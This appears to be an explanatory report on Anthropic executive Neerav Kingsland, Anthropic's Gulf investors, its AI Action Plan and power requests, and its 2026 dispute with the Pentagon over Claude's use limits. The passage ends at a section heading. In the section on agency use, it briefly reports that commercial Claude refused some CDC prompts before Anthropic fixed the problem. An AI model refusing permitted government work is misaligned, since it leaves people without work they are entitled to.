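# Neerav Kingsland on AI, National Security and Anthropic's Work with Government

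## Who is Neerav Kingsland, and what has he said about AI and national security?

Neerav Kingsland is a business executive at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, where he has led work on fundraising, sales and partnerships. He previously worked in school reform and philanthropy. He has made few public remarks about AI, and they concern its place in history and its use by large businesses. No remark by him on defense, energy or the government's use of AI was found, though a longer search might find one.

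All seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, a rival, in 2020. By May 2026 the company had around 3,000 employees, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to an organization chart from the technology news outlet The Information. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must legally balance shareholders' profit against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

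Claude is a frontier AI model, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments treat these models as a security issue largely because the same skills can be used for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders fix them but also helps attackers break in. The US military has been trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries, according to documents obtained by the news site The Intercept. In biology, people fear that a model that can guide a vaccine researcher through laboratory work could also guide someone who wants to make a weapon.

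AI can also give a state a military advantage. Armies and spy agencies have more data than their analysts can read, so a state with better models may see and decide faster than its rivals. Anthropic made a version of this argument in a May 2026 policy paper, saying that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to hack governments and companies and to strengthen its army. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, replied that the United States is also eagerly using AI for intelligence and military purposes. Both assume that AI matters to state power. Because private companies build the technology, their choice of customers and investors is also a security question, so a business executive's work touches on national security.

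### From New Orleans schools to Anthropic

Kingsland left small-town Indiana at 18 to study English at Tulane University in New Orleans because he wanted to be a novelist. In 1999 he tutored at a public school there, which he later described as dangerous and falling apart, with no teaching going on. He then attended Yale Law School, interrupting his studies for six months to work at a war crimes tribunal in Sierra Leone, on the team defending a leader of a civil defense force. He called the experience the most humbling of his life. Most of this comes from Education Next's *By the Company It Keeps*, an undated interview with the education writer Andy Smarick that refers to 2013 as the present.

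After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, Sarah Usdin recruited Kingsland out of law school to help found New Schools for New Orleans, a nonprofit that launched and supported charter schools (publicly funded schools run by independent organizations). When he was leaving after eight years, he told Hess (2014) that he had started on the legal side, moved to staffing and then to opening schools, and run the organization day to day before becoming its chief executive. Mead (2011) profiled him while he was chief strategy officer. By the time Hess (2012) interviewed him as the new chief executive, 80 percent of the city's pupils attended charter schools.

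Kingsland then moved into philanthropy when the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015) hired him as a senior education fellow to oversee its work on schools. A biography at Ed Post, an education website, also lists him as chief executive of the Hastings Fund, where he led the charitable giving of Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who now sits on Anthropic's board. In 2018 Hastings and the former Enron executive John Arnold launched The City Fund to spread this kind of school reform to other cities, with Kingsland as managing partner. The two men said they had put in $100 million each, according to Ultican (2018), a fierce opponent who saw the fund as an attempt to destroy public education.

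Little is documented about how Kingsland moved from there into AI. A speaker biography from the telecoms trade show MWC Barcelona, *Neerav Kingsland*, says he coached founders of AI safety start-ups before he joined Anthropic, but doesn't name the start-ups or give dates.

Kingsland's title at Anthropic varies by source. He was head of strategic partnerships in September 2023, according to a press release from the consulting firm BCG (2023). His MWC Barcelona biography, undated but online by October 2024, lists him as Chief Business Officer. The most recent dated title is Head of Strategic Initiatives, in *Behind the Investment* (2026), which Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Salesforce, published on February 12, 2026. It is hard to tell whether his job became larger, smaller or just different, because Anthropic grew about tenfold over roughly the same period,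 and job titles are a poor guide to responsibilities in a company growing that fast.

### His own words, from 2013 to 2026

Kingsland was interested in AI about a decade before he began working in it. Around 2013, Smarick asked him which big ideas outside education gripped him. Kingsland joked about keeping tabs on "our future overlords", then said he thought AI would be "the next major disruption in humanity", after language, farming, industry and information. He added that AI raised the question of what it means to be sentient, and that thinking about it put education reform in context.

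That was a strong claim for 2013, when few people outside the field gave AI much thought. But it was only about the scale of the disruption. He did not mention weapons or rival states, or ask what a government should do in response.

Later in the interview, in answer to a question about travel, Kingsland said he most wanted to visit China, because it had committed some of the last century's worst atrocities and had also lifted more people out of poverty than any other country, all while violating Western norms such as democracy. Whether it would become a stable middle-income country was, he said, "simply one of the most important issues of our time". If this was a worry, it was about how China would develop at home. He did not connect it to his remark on AI, which answered a separate question, so the two remarks don't amount to an early version of the argument that democracies must stay ahead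 of China in AI.

Kingsland did have a view of government's role in schools, which he called "relinquishment." He thought educators should run schools, families should choose among them, and government should hold the schools accountable for performance and equity. He did not apply this view to AI companies in the interview, though a reader easily could, with private firms building the models and the state checking the results. The analogy is imperfect because a stolen or misused model could harm people who never chose it, whereas a failing school harms its own pupils.

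By September 2023 he was speaking for Anthropic, in a release about a deal that gave BCG's consultants and clients access to Claude 2, the company's model at the time. He said business leaders wanted AI's benefits "while managing risks responsibly", and he praised BCG as an advocate of safe deployment. The setting suggests he meant risks to companies, since a BCG executive, Sylvain Duranton, described the harm from getting AI wrong in the same release as financial and reputational damage to companies. The closest the release comes to government is BCG's mention of a workshop on AI that it and Anthropic had held at the United Nations the week before, which Kingsland did not discuss.

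The Salesforce Ventures account dates from 2026, but Kingsland's main remark in it describes his team's thinking in early 2023, when Salesforce first invested. "We're not optimizing for next week's viral demo," he said. The team was thinking of the moment when a business asks a model "to write sensitive code or analyze a complex medical trial". The commercial strategy was to give up some attention now to win customers for whom a wrong answer has serious consequences. Kingsland's examples were a business's code and a medical trial, and Salesforce Ventures went on to name customers such as Barclays and Coinbase, so "sensitive" probably doesn't refer to government work, though a defense ministry would presumably want the same reliability.

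He also said there that he valued having an investor "who you can trust", and credited Salesforce Ventures with introducing Anthropic to the right people early on. He was talking about an American software company, and trust is a much harder question when the investor is a foreign state.

### Money from the Gulf

Training frontier models is extremely expensive, and some of the largest pools of capital belong to sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Taking money from an authoritarian state raises two problems for a company that presents itself as a defender of democracies. The state gets richer if the company succeeds, and it may also gain influence, because a company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep its current investors happy.

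Anthropic had previously declined Saudi money, according to a CNBC report that The American Bazaar cited when the policy changed. The change came to light in July 2025 through a leaked message to staff from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder. He told them that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and conceded that this would "enrich dictators", which he called a real downside. But he wrote that a rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared this with his earlier position that democracies need to decide on what terms powerful AI arrives.

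Amodei argued that Anthropic would struggle to keep up with its rivals without Gulf capital. According to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025), he proposed keeping the investment narrow in scope and purely financial as a safeguard. That is consistent with his earlier position if the danger lies in who controls powerful AI, since a shareholder with no say over the company doesn't change who controls it. But a passive stake does nothing to help if the danger lies in who grows rich and strong from AI, as Amodei more or less admitted.

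About six weeks after the leak, on September 2, 2025, the company announced it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Anthropic (2025) listed the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among nineteen "significant investors". The fund did not lead the round, and the announcement gave no figure for its share.

Gulf investment then grew. In February 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that draws on the emirate's sovereign wealth, co-led Anthropic's next round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). That round raised $30 billion. MGX then took part in a $65 billion round, in which Qatar's fund also invested again, as reported in Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. It bought more shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November. By then MGX had a paper gain of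 about $20 billion, according to an MGX spokesperson cited in Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). MGX also has stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic could not have kept Abu Dhabi out of frontier AI by refusing its money.

Biddle objects to Anthropic's lack of candor as much as to the money. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic urged the US and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments but didn't mention that one such government owns part of the company. Biddle called this a double standard. His criticism of the omission is fair, since readers of a paper about authoritarian AI would want to know about the stake.

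Anthropic has a better answer on control. Under the share structure in the S-1, a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects the directors who will make up a majority of the board, so no Gulf fund can outvote this arrangement. But an investor can also apply pressure by hesitating to invest more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which makes it hard to pressure today. He also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Revenue will cover part of that, but if it falls short, the richest funds will matter again.

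Investors can also affect Anthropic's relations with its own government. In *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) found that some investors held opposite views of the company's dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026.

It is unclear whether Kingsland had a part in the Gulf decision. The MWC Barcelona biography credits him with leading "efforts in fundraising", and his comments on Salesforce fit that, but neither places him in talks with Qatar or Abu Dhabi. Krishna Rao has been responsible for financial strategy since becoming chief financial officer in May 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), and the company quoted him on the September 2025 round.

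### Who speaks for Anthropic on security

Amodei is Anthropic's main voice. He wrote the Gulf message and spoke for the company during the Pentagon dispute. Not everything he writes is a settled position. In March 2026 he apologized for the tone of another leaked memo, which attacked OpenAI, and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Fortune, 2026). The Gulf message was also internal, though the investments that followed match it closely.

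Jack Clark, another co-founder, has headed the company's policy work. Tarun Chhabra is its head of national security policy. From 2021 to 2025 he coordinated technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council, where he led the development of US policy on export controls, which limit what technology, such as advanced chips, can go abroad. According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, he also coordinated US strategy for technology competition with China. Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House covered export controls on chips, among other subjects.

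## What did Anthropic ask the White House for in 2025, including power and computing?

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked companies and the public for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, the AI policy programme it published that July. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6 with a ten-page submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Kingsland does not appear in the document.

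Anthropic based its requests on a forecast that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined this as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use any interface open to a person doing digital work. The system would also reason on its own through tasks lasting days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections. In a public summary of the submission, Anthropic was more definite and said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. On that schedule, the administration that received the submission would still be in office when the technology arrived. The requests on chips and power would be much less urgent if the technology arrived ten years later than forecast.

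### Testing, chips and theft

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model for national security risks, and the White House gave that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Anthropic also wanted tighter export controls on chips. It asked the government to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which is weak for initial training but good at generating text, and to demand anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries before they host more than 50,000 American chips in a data center. It also asked for more enforcement money and a cut in the number of chips that many countries could order without review, then set at 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $40 million. The administration backed location checks on chips and new controls on parts for chip-making machines in its plan. But Trump had already scrapped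 the rule containing the 1,700-chip limit, as the think tank CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) records, and his administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China for 15 percent of the revenue, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025). Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. He said the best American designs were around four times as capable as China's and were made in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that controls may speed up China's own high-end chip industry and put its supply chains beyond the reach of later controls. Anthropic replies that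 China will pursue self-reliance whatever the US sells it. The disagreement is mostly about timing, since a few years' delay matters a lot if powerful AI is close, and much less if AI takes decades to change armies, as Ding found that electricity did.

Model theft would undo much of the benefit of these controls, because the thief would get a model trained on restricted chips without having to train it. Anthropic therefore asked for classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share warnings, and for faster security clearances for industry staff. It also asked for new federal security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models, and a study of what extra security highly autonomous models might need. The White House told the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help developers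 protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It also ordered standards for high-security data centers, but for military and intelligence use, which is narrower than Anthropic's request. The plan doesn't mention security clearances.

### Government adoption and the economy

On the economic side, Anthropic proposed that the administration find every case where a federal employee processes text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work. The company thought this would raise productivity and cut delays, for instance in tax processing and at the Social Security Administration. The proposal would also make the government a very large customer for companies like Anthropic. The White House went nearly as far, telling agencies to ensure, to the extent practicable, that every employee whose work could benefit has access to a frontier language model.

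Anthropic also wanted better statistics so that the government would notice early if AI began to disrupt jobs. It proposed adding questions about what people use AI for to Census surveys of time use and of businesses. It also asked the White House and Congress to examine how AI might change the tax base, presumably because so much tax comes from wages. The plan called for agencies to study AI's effects with data they already collect and for a research hub at the Department of Labor, but it did not address the tax base.

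Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the day the plan came out, welcomed its measures on infrastructure, federal adoption, testing and research into how models work, and said that many of them reflected the company's submission. This slightly overstated the overlap. Anthropic credited the plan with tasking the White House budget office to address "resource constraints" on federal adoption, but that phrase comes from Anthropic's own letter. The plan assigns the budget office work on deregulation and pilot projects, and does not direct it to find money.

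Anthropic criticized the plan over the H20, where it wanted the controls to stay, and over transparency. It wanted leading developers to be required to report publicly on their safety tests, ideally under a single national standard. Its March letter had asked the government only to "encourage" companies to share such information, so Anthropic was faulting the White House for omitting a rule it had not clearly requested. It also restated its opposition to blocking state AI laws while the federal government fails to act. The plan doesn't ban such laws, but it tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding. Amodei later cited Anthropic's praise for the plan as evidence that the company agreed with the administration on key areas of AI policy.

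### The case for 50 gigawatts

Anthropic's biggest request in physical terms was for electricity. In March 2025 it projected that training a single frontier model would require computing clusters drawing about 5 gigawatts (GW) by 2027. It suggested a national target of 50 additional GW for the AI industry by that year. *How much energy does AI really need?* (Stepler, 2026) puts New York City's summer peak demand at about 11 GW, so the target meant adding about four and a half times that amount in under three years.

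Anthropic presented this as a security matter. It argued that without enough power at home, American developers might move their work abroad, where a foreign government could steal the models or hold them hostage. It warned that authoritarian regimes were already using cheap energy to attract AI companies. The articles it cited were about the Middle East, where Anthropic itself sought investors that July.

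That same month, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) set out the company's case at length. It kept the 50 GW figure but moved the date to 2028, and the figure now referred to the total capacity US AI would need, whereas the March target had been for additional power. Anthropic now expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center in 2028, so its estimate for 2027 had fallen by more than half in four months. In February 2026 the company wrote that the industry would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years". A month later Benjamin Della Rocca, a national security lead at Anthropic, still gave the date as 2028, though he told the same audience that AI's exact energy needs were uncertain.

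If a handful of American companies each need about 5 GW for their largest training run, frontier training takes 20 to 25 GW. Many experts expect inference, or running finished models for users, to need at least as much again, bringing the total to 40 to 50 GW or more. Training needs huge amounts of power in a few places, while inference works better in smaller data centers spread around the country, close to users.

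Most outside estimates are similar to Anthropic's figure or higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that AI computing equipment in the United States would need 56 GW by 2028, not counting cooling. The RAND Corporation projected 117 GW worldwide. The US accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, so its share would be around 55 GW. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government lab, estimated 74 to 132 GW for all American data centers, including those that do no AI work.

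But forecasts of AI's power demand vary widely. In 2023 the equipment maker Schneider Electric expected AI to need only 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028, roughly a seventh of RAND's later figure. RAND extrapolated from trends in chip production, which assumes that chip buyers can find enough electricity. Because that is in doubt, estimates like RAND's are better read as what the industry would use if power were not a constraint.

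Running 50 GW of AI capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would take 438 terawatt-hours, about 11 percent of the roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours the United States used annually in the early 2020s. Actual use would be lower, since no data center runs at full capacity all year. The Berkeley lab thinks data centers of all kinds could use around 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction*. The bottom of the lab's capacity range, 74 GW, would come to about 16 percent if it ran constantly, so the lab must expect data centers to draw well below their capacity on average. At half capacity, Anthropic's 50 GW would be between 5 and 6 percent of consumption. That is still a large amount for one industry to need so quickly in a country where electricity demand had grown by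 less than 1 percent a year for two decades.

Anthropic most often compares the United States with China, which added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. This somewhat overstates China's advantage, because Anthropic's source for the figure is an analysis of record solar and wind building, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less over a year than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear plant. Chhabra also compared spare capacity, which may be more informative. He told the Senate that China keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep a reserve of 15 percent. Chinese planners can therefore use spare power for a new data center, whereas an American utility may have to build something first.

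### How Anthropic proposed to build it

Anthropic calculated that to finish a gigawatt-scale data center by 2028, developers would have to get most of their permits by 2026, because they need those permits before they start construction, which could take up to two years. Many of the approvals take longer on average than that schedule allowed. The company looked for ways around each delay, most of which the president could use without a new law.

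Anthropic first suggested that the Departments of Defense and Energy lease federal sites in the western states to data center developers. The sites would be close to other federal land where the developers could get power, and state zoning rules would not apply there. State and local zoning takes years and is one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. Leasing federal land would require an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which can also take years, but the federal government controls how fast it goes.

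To speed up those reviews, the government would study the general effects of AI data centers before anyone chose a site, and reuse the findings for each project. Agencies would also reuse older studies, such as a 2024 review of solar power covering more than 30 million acres of federal land. They would write more "categorical exclusions", which let kinds of projects that normally do little environmental harm skip detailed review.

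Power lines were a harder problem. The US built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s, and state approval is a major cause of delay. Lines that cross only federal land don't need state approval. For other lines, Anthropic pointed to a 2005 law that lets the Department of Energy become a partner in a private company's project. State regulators have no jurisdiction over the department, so its involvement can replace their approval. However, the law covers only the regions that two federal power agencies serve.

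Anthropic also wanted to shorten the time a new power plant needs to get a utility's approval to join the grid, typically four to six years, to two or three. Utilities could let data centers connect sooner if the owners agree to use less power on days of peak demand. They could also auction places in the queue or assess projects in batches. As a last resort, the president could order connections under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. Anthropic conceded that this could be difficult politically and in practice.

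The White House adopted much of the permitting agenda. Its plan called for new categorical exclusions, federal sites for data centers and their power plants, better use of existing power lines, and new geothermal and nuclear power. The executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* directed the White House's environmental council to coordinate the exclusions. Anthropic's detailed report came out in the same month as the plan and was probably too late to shape it, but the March letter had already asked for faster permits and the use of federal property. The plan set no target in gigawatts and did not adopt the ideas of bypassing state regulators on power lines or forcing utilities to connect data centers.

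Environmentalists cited the nationwide water permit among their main worries, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules*, because companies could build without first telling the public how a data center would affect local water. Anthropic had also proposed a nationwide permit, but the White House added that developers need not give notice before construction.

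It is hard to say how much of the 50 GW now exists, but Anthropic's position suggests power is still scarce. In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, the company warned that access to power can limit its data center expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). The same article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had taken over orders for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators. If the report is right, those generators would not quite power the single 2 GW training run Anthropic had forecast for 2027.

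The choice of gas is also a change from 2025, when Anthropic thought that solar, batteries and geothermal might prove the most economical sources for training over the next few years. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*, reported the new plans in October 2026, as the company prepared to go public. Some of the planned data centers will have gas generation on site, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). Anthropic probably chose on-site generation because a company that makes its own power doesn't have to wait as long for the grid.

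### Who pays for the power?

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. Connecting them may require new lines and substations, whose cost utilities spread across all customers, and their demand pushes up the price of power. The consulting firm ICF estimated that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030 (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a Bloomberg finding that wholesale power near data centers cost as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier. The worry about bills is reasonable, although that figure is the worst case and wholesale power is only part of a household bill. Della Rocca himself acknowledged that rapid building can raise prices.

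Anthropic responded in February 2026 by promising to cover the price increases that its data centers cause. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, described this as paying the full cost of the electricity the data centers use, but Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* goes beyond that ordinary obligation. The company will pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that would otherwise fall on other customers. It will "work to" bring enough new generation online to match its use, and until then it will estimate how much its demand has raised prices and cover the increase. It is also investing in systems that cut its consumption at peak times.

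The biggest gap in the promises is that they cover data centers partners develop for Anthropic's own work, but not capacity it leases in existing ones. For leased capacity, the company says only that it is "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. Anthropic has committed to buy a lot of computing power from others, so leased capacity could account for a large part of its electricity use.

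Anthropic also did not explain how it would calculate its effect on prices, which is difficult when many companies are adding demand to the same grid. Fast Company's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) called the plan short on details in its headline. The cost of grid upgrades can also be hard to assign. An expert told Paullin (2026), in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, that a substation next to a data center clearly serves that data center, but the beneficiaries of an upgrade to a regional system are much harder to identify. A company could pay for every upgrade that its own connection requires and still leave other customers paying for part of the regional upgrades.

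Anthropic's pledge is also voluntary. Microsoft and OpenAI had made similar ones in January, and the White House announced its own version with leading technology companies in March. In July the White House added nearly 200 utilities, developers, governors and others, and said its pledge would now cover 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Trump had described the original as "PR help", according to Boak. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reported that Congress was moving to put protections for customers into law. A law could let regulators check the companies' calculations, whereas under Anthropic's pledge customers depend on an estimate that the company makes with utilities and experts it has yet to name.

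## How have US agencies used Claude, and why did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out?

Defense and intelligence agencies were already using Claude when Anthropic urged the White House in March 2025 to spread AI through the federal government. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to work on classified networks, starting in June 2024. Less than two years later, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems. The lawsuits that followed made much of this history public, including emails between the two sides.

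### From classified networks to a $1 offer

The military got Claude largely through contractors such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and spy agencies. These contractors built Anthropic's model into products for the military. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*, Anthropic announced in April 2025 that it was using Palantir's FedStart program, which helps software companies meet federal security rules. Staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, also gained access to Claude that year.

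National security agencies also have their own versions of the model, called Claude Gov. The Pentagon began using them in March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial Claude has safeguards that can spot harmful requests as they arrive and sometimes block them. Claude Gov only gives prompts a risk score, which Anthropic can't see and which doesn't block anything. The rules for military users were also looser, and by January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

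In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, but government lawyers later cited the refusals as a reason to distrust the company.

The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, described the early work as planning pilot projects and having technical staff solve problems alongside troops.

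In August the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced a deal that opened Claude to all three branches of government. Agencies would pay $1 for a year. OpenAI and Google made similar offers, so the companies were probably competing for users first and hoping for income later. Jensen, a sales executive who does the kind of commercial work Kingsland has also led, said hundreds of thousands of government workers already used Claude. Jensen was speaking at an event meant to win more federal customers.

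Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the military uses Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Little is public about particular missions. News reports linked Claude to the operation of January 3, 2026, in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role is unclear. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that armed forces most likely use models like Claude for text, code, analysis and simulation, and not to make decisions to kill. That fits Amodei's list, though analysis and planning can shape a strike even if a human picks the target.

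### How the talks broke down

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two that had always been in its terms for the military. The Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

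Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits. As far as Amodei knew, the limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The argument was mostly about future uses and who had the right to set the terms.

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. His worry was reasonable, even if the offer was well meant, because a commander with minutes to act can't wait for a supplier to answer a call.

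Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of a later appeals ruling. Anthropic suggested the concern was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else.

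On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential.

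The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Talks with Anthropic continued, though, and on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

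### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case is that voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do. If a supplier adds its own limits, unelected people make part of that decision. This argument applies whether or not Claude is safe. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, made a similar argument in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). She wrote that Anthropic had "overreached" and should have taken its worries about surveillance law to Congress. Her view carries weight because she had no reason to side with the Trump administration. She also found it unclear why the Pentagon wanted to analyze Americans' data with AI, since the FBI would typically do such counterterrorism work.

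Anthropic based its case on the limits of the technology and gaps in the law. Amodei wrote that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

On surveillance, he gave the example of records the government can buy without a warrant, such as Americans' movements and web browsing. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life across the whole population. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this because no law yet forbids it.

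Manufacturers often say what their products can't safely do, and the argument about weapons would stop applying as models improve. The surveillance argument is harder to reconcile with Neuberger's, because Anthropic was refusing to support something it agreed might be legal. But Congress can take years to update a law, and in the meantime a supplier that objects can do little except rule out the use in its contract. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, which Amodei said was its right, so such a refusal isn't a veto.

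The Takshashila Institution partly blames Anthropic, saying the company and its rivals spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for controls on its spread. If AI is that powerful, an elected government has a stronger claim to control it than a company does. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits this reasoning well, but the designation fits it less well because Michael's memo supporting it was mainly about whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic as a supplier. He could have made the same complaint about a company that had never warned about AI's dangers. Takshashila also thought Anthropic would probably settle and accept "all lawful purposes", but the company was still fighting in court in November.

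### What the designation does to a supplier and its customers

Hegseth's letter to Anthropic cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law that grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion must address the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress, and Pentagon rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

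A supplier with this label can't sell products for those systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. The label restricts the supplier's customers much less than Hegseth's post implied. A defense contractor has to keep Claude out of the covered military work but can keep using it elsewhere in its business. Amodei (2026) told customers in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that the label applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Section 3252 doesn't allow the secretary to bar a company from other agencies or to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with it.

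Many customers were alarmed anyway. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with questions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies cut off access within days. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained fully in force.

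On March 5 a group of former military leaders, technology executives and policy experts protested to the leaders of Congress's armed services committees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) gives their letter in full. The signatories included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and three former secretaries of the Navy or Air Force. They called it a "category error" to use a law meant for foreign threats against an American company that had declined to remove safeguards. They warned that technology companies would see government contracts as a risk to their survival. They thought Anthropic's two limits were sound but, like Neuberger, wanted Congress to define them.

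### Two laws and two rulings

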